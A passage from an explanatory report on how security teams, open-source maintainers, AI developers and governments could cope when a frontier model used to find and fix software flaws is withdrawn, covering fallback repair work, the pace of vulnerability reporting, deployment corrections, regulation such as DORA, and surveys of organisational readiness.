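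A longer period of secrecy is risky if other people know about the flaw. *SoK* describes a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported, within six weeks, the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. If something similar happened to the hospital company, it would have to publish a workaround at once, before its fix was ready.

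The engineers finish the delayed fix on Wednesday of the third week, 19 days after the withdrawal. Fable 5 was also unavailable for 19 days. If this team's model returned that Wednesday, the engineers would already have done 39 of the 53 days of work by hand. If it didn't, they would finish the rest on Wednesday of the fourth week, provided no new reports arrived. Hospitals would still have to install the updates.

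When the model returns, the team should have it check the handwritten fixes, since engineers make mistakes too. *SoK* cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% had not fully removed the flaw. The team should also review anything the fallback wrote, remove temporary protections that are no longer needed, and record how long each repair took. Those records would provide better estimates for the next plan than the guesses in the table.

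### Reports that maintainers can finish alone

People who send reports can make a withdrawal easier or harder for maintainers. In an April 2026 message on Openwall's security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI. He said maintainers were relying on similar tools to write the fixes. Maintainers could lose those tools in a withdrawal.

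*SoK* compares how many reports led to fixes under different programmes.

| Programme | How reports reached the people fixing them | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the project's own workflow | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters | Selected reports | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 94% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 24% |
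| Anthropic, after an outside firm's review | In bulk | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 5% |

The table suggests that maintainers fix a larger share of reports when finders send fewer, better-checked ones. But the programmes cover different software over different periods, and some of the bulk reports were recent or wrong. *SoK* warns that how reports are sent can't by itself explain the differences. No one appears to have slowed reporting to randomly chosen projects and compared the results with those of other projects.

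Anthropic's policy is to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many vulnerability reports, except for flaws that attackers are already using. That pace should change with circumstances, so if a maintainer loses access to its AI model, the sender could hold back less serious findings until the maintainer catches up. An attacker might find one of those flaws in the meantime, but reporting it to a maintainer with no time to read the report would do little to prevent that.

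Filtering out bad vulnerability reports isn't enough to keep maintainers' workload manageable. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts how curl stopped paying for reports after the share of valid ones fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025. Reports kept arriving at the same rate, and although their quality later improved, the founder, Daniel Stenberg, was then spending hours a day on good ones. The Atlantic Council cites curl's lead developer as saying that the rate of reports had doubled in a year.

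*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes judging a reporting programme by how many accepted fixes it produces for each hour that maintainers spend. Suppose one finder sends 100 brief reports that take an hour each to read and lead to 10 fixes. Another includes tests and draft patches in 20 reports that take half an hour each and lead to 12 fixes. Ten hours of the maintainers' time yields one fix from the first finder's reports and twelve from the second's.

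A report should contain everything a maintainer needs to finish the fix with ordinary tools, including the exact version, a working reproducer with instructions, the cause of the flaw, and a proposed patch with tests. Notes on failed attempts would also help. A link to a session in the finder's AI account is not a substitute because it may stop working. Anthropic includes a candidate patch when it has one and labels where it came from. *SoK* recommends sending only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix, but presents this as its own deduction. Two bug bounty programmes now require proof with each report, but nobody has measured the effect.

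### How developers and governments could soften a withdrawal

Three years before the June order, O'Brien, Ee and Williams considered how a developer should respond if a model proves dangerous after release in *Deployment corrections* (2023). They proposed measures short of a shutdown, such as blocking particular users, limiting how much people can use the model, removing features or banning risky applications. They also wanted developers and customers with safety-critical work to agree on fallbacks in advance. The customer might keep access through an approved list, return to an older model, or switch to ordinary software or human operators.

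Two hypothetical incidents in the paper show when exempting some customers from restrictions might work. In one, a company limits use for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers have a leaked model that can break into approved accounts, so the company cuts off everyone. Exempting security teams is therefore safer if their accounts are hard to steal.

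O'Brien and colleagues also expected that withdrawing a model would become harder as more customers depended on it. They noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. Fable 5 was also available for three days.

Later work has developed these ideas but has not tested them in an emergency. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the proposal and adds that developers need continuous monitoring and agreed thresholds for acting. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines whether providers document how they would slow or suspend access, retire a model with notice, or close a whole platform in a catastrophe. It finds that four providers had only partial procedures of this kind, and most of its examples concern the ordinary retirement of models.

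A provider that plans to retire a model should give customers a period of notice while the model still works. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites research on web services by Yasmin and colleagues (2020), who recommend warning developers and telling them about alternatives before removing a service. In an emergency, a provider could at least offer read-only access to past work, but none seems to guarantee it.

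An exemption could start by letting vetted defenders use the model to finish and test repairs already under way, but not to search for new flaws. Defenders would benefit less than with full access, but so would anyone who stole an account. A government order would have to permit this.

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments that control frontier models to publish their criteria for restricting those models. They also want those governments to encourage developers to let cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries keep access when others lose it. They say other countries should list the loss of a model in their national risk registers and require operators of critical infrastructure to plan for it. Those countries should also negotiate guarantees of advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access ends.

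Such guarantees would help, but a country shouldn't rely on them alone. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, because America could still deny access to GPS in a crisis. A government might similarly break a negotiated promise of access if it believed that a model threatened its own security. The promise is most useful for restoring allies' access quickly, while a local fallback lets them keep working until then.

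### Official guidance

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US presidential memorandum NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, directs national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. The Commerce Department's order a week later gave every user of Fable 5 a reason to avoid depending on one supplier too.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has put more emphasis on adopting AI than on losing it. It has urged defenders to adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do, and its head has warned that the first organisations AI exposes will be those that neglect basic security. Basic security is also useful when a frontier model is withdrawn, because patching, careful control of passwords and monitoring do not depend on one, but the advice does not cover how a team should hand over a half-finished repair.

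The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must test their continuity plans for computer systems at least once a year. For outside technology services that support critical or important functions, they also need documented, tested exit plans that identify alternatives and explain how to move the work and data. Contracts for these services must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

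DORA was not written for frontier models, and a bank would have to decide whether the model it uses to find security flaws supports a critical or important function. The transition period would also be of little use if a government ordered the supplier to stop providing the model. Even so, a bank that had tested moving its work to another supplier would be better prepared than one that had only negotiated a notice period.

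Operators of power, water and other essential services have less specific help. Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian research agency, reviewed AI risks to critical infrastructure in another survey titled *SoK*. They found that existing frameworks offer operators limited guidance on models controlled by vendors. They call for fallback procedures and incident plans written specifically for AI, but do not test any.

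### How many organisations are prepared

Most of the available surveys cover AI in business generally, and vendors ran several of them. IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, surveyed 1,000 senior executives, according to Rallies. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports more of the results. Keepit, a backup company, surveyed 301 IT decision-makers in six countries, according to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) and CFOtech UK's *Keepit survey finds gap in AI disaster recovery plans* (2026). ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, also ran a poll.

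| Who ran the survey | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| IBM | 81% expected severe or critical disruption from a seven-day vendor outage; 91% did not fully understand their AI dependencies |
| Zapier | 74% of more than 500 US executives said losing their main AI vendor would disrupt operations |
| Keepit | 94% were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents; 32% tested those plans monthly |
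| ISACA | 12% had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI; 56% did not know how long halting an AI system would take |

Keepit's results suggest that companies are more confident than their practices justify, though comparing the two percentages exaggerates the gap. A company that tests its plan every three months would count among the 68% that do not test monthly. Only 41% had significantly changed their recovery planning in response to faster adoption of AI, though some of the others may already have had a suitable plan. Keepit also asked about failures involving AI agents, where recovery often means restoring damaged data rather than replacing a model.

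ISACA asked about stopping an AI system on purpose, which is a different problem from working without one. But in both cases, a company has to know where it uses a model before it can safely switch it off or replace it. IBM found that 91% lack a full understanding of their dependencies, so many would probably discover some of those uses only during a withdrawal.

Some of these organisations have already dealt with smaller disruptions, though this doesn't prove that they could replace a model overnight. IBM's respondents reported an average of six such disruptions in two years, with causes including price increases, new limits on use and the retirement of models. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) surveyed 975 leaders in 13 markets, and 55% of those in Australia and New Zealand said cyber breaches had already disrupted their AI supply chains.

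The surveys don't show how many security teams could finish their open repairs without their main model. A useful survey would record when a team last switched the model off, how many repairs it completed that day and how many of those fixes later proved wrong. *AI Debris* (2026), which proposes a formal procedure for withdrawing AI systems, uses the term "paper compliance" for organisations that have the right documents but can't act on them. A team that has never worked a day without its model can't be sure it could act on its own plans.
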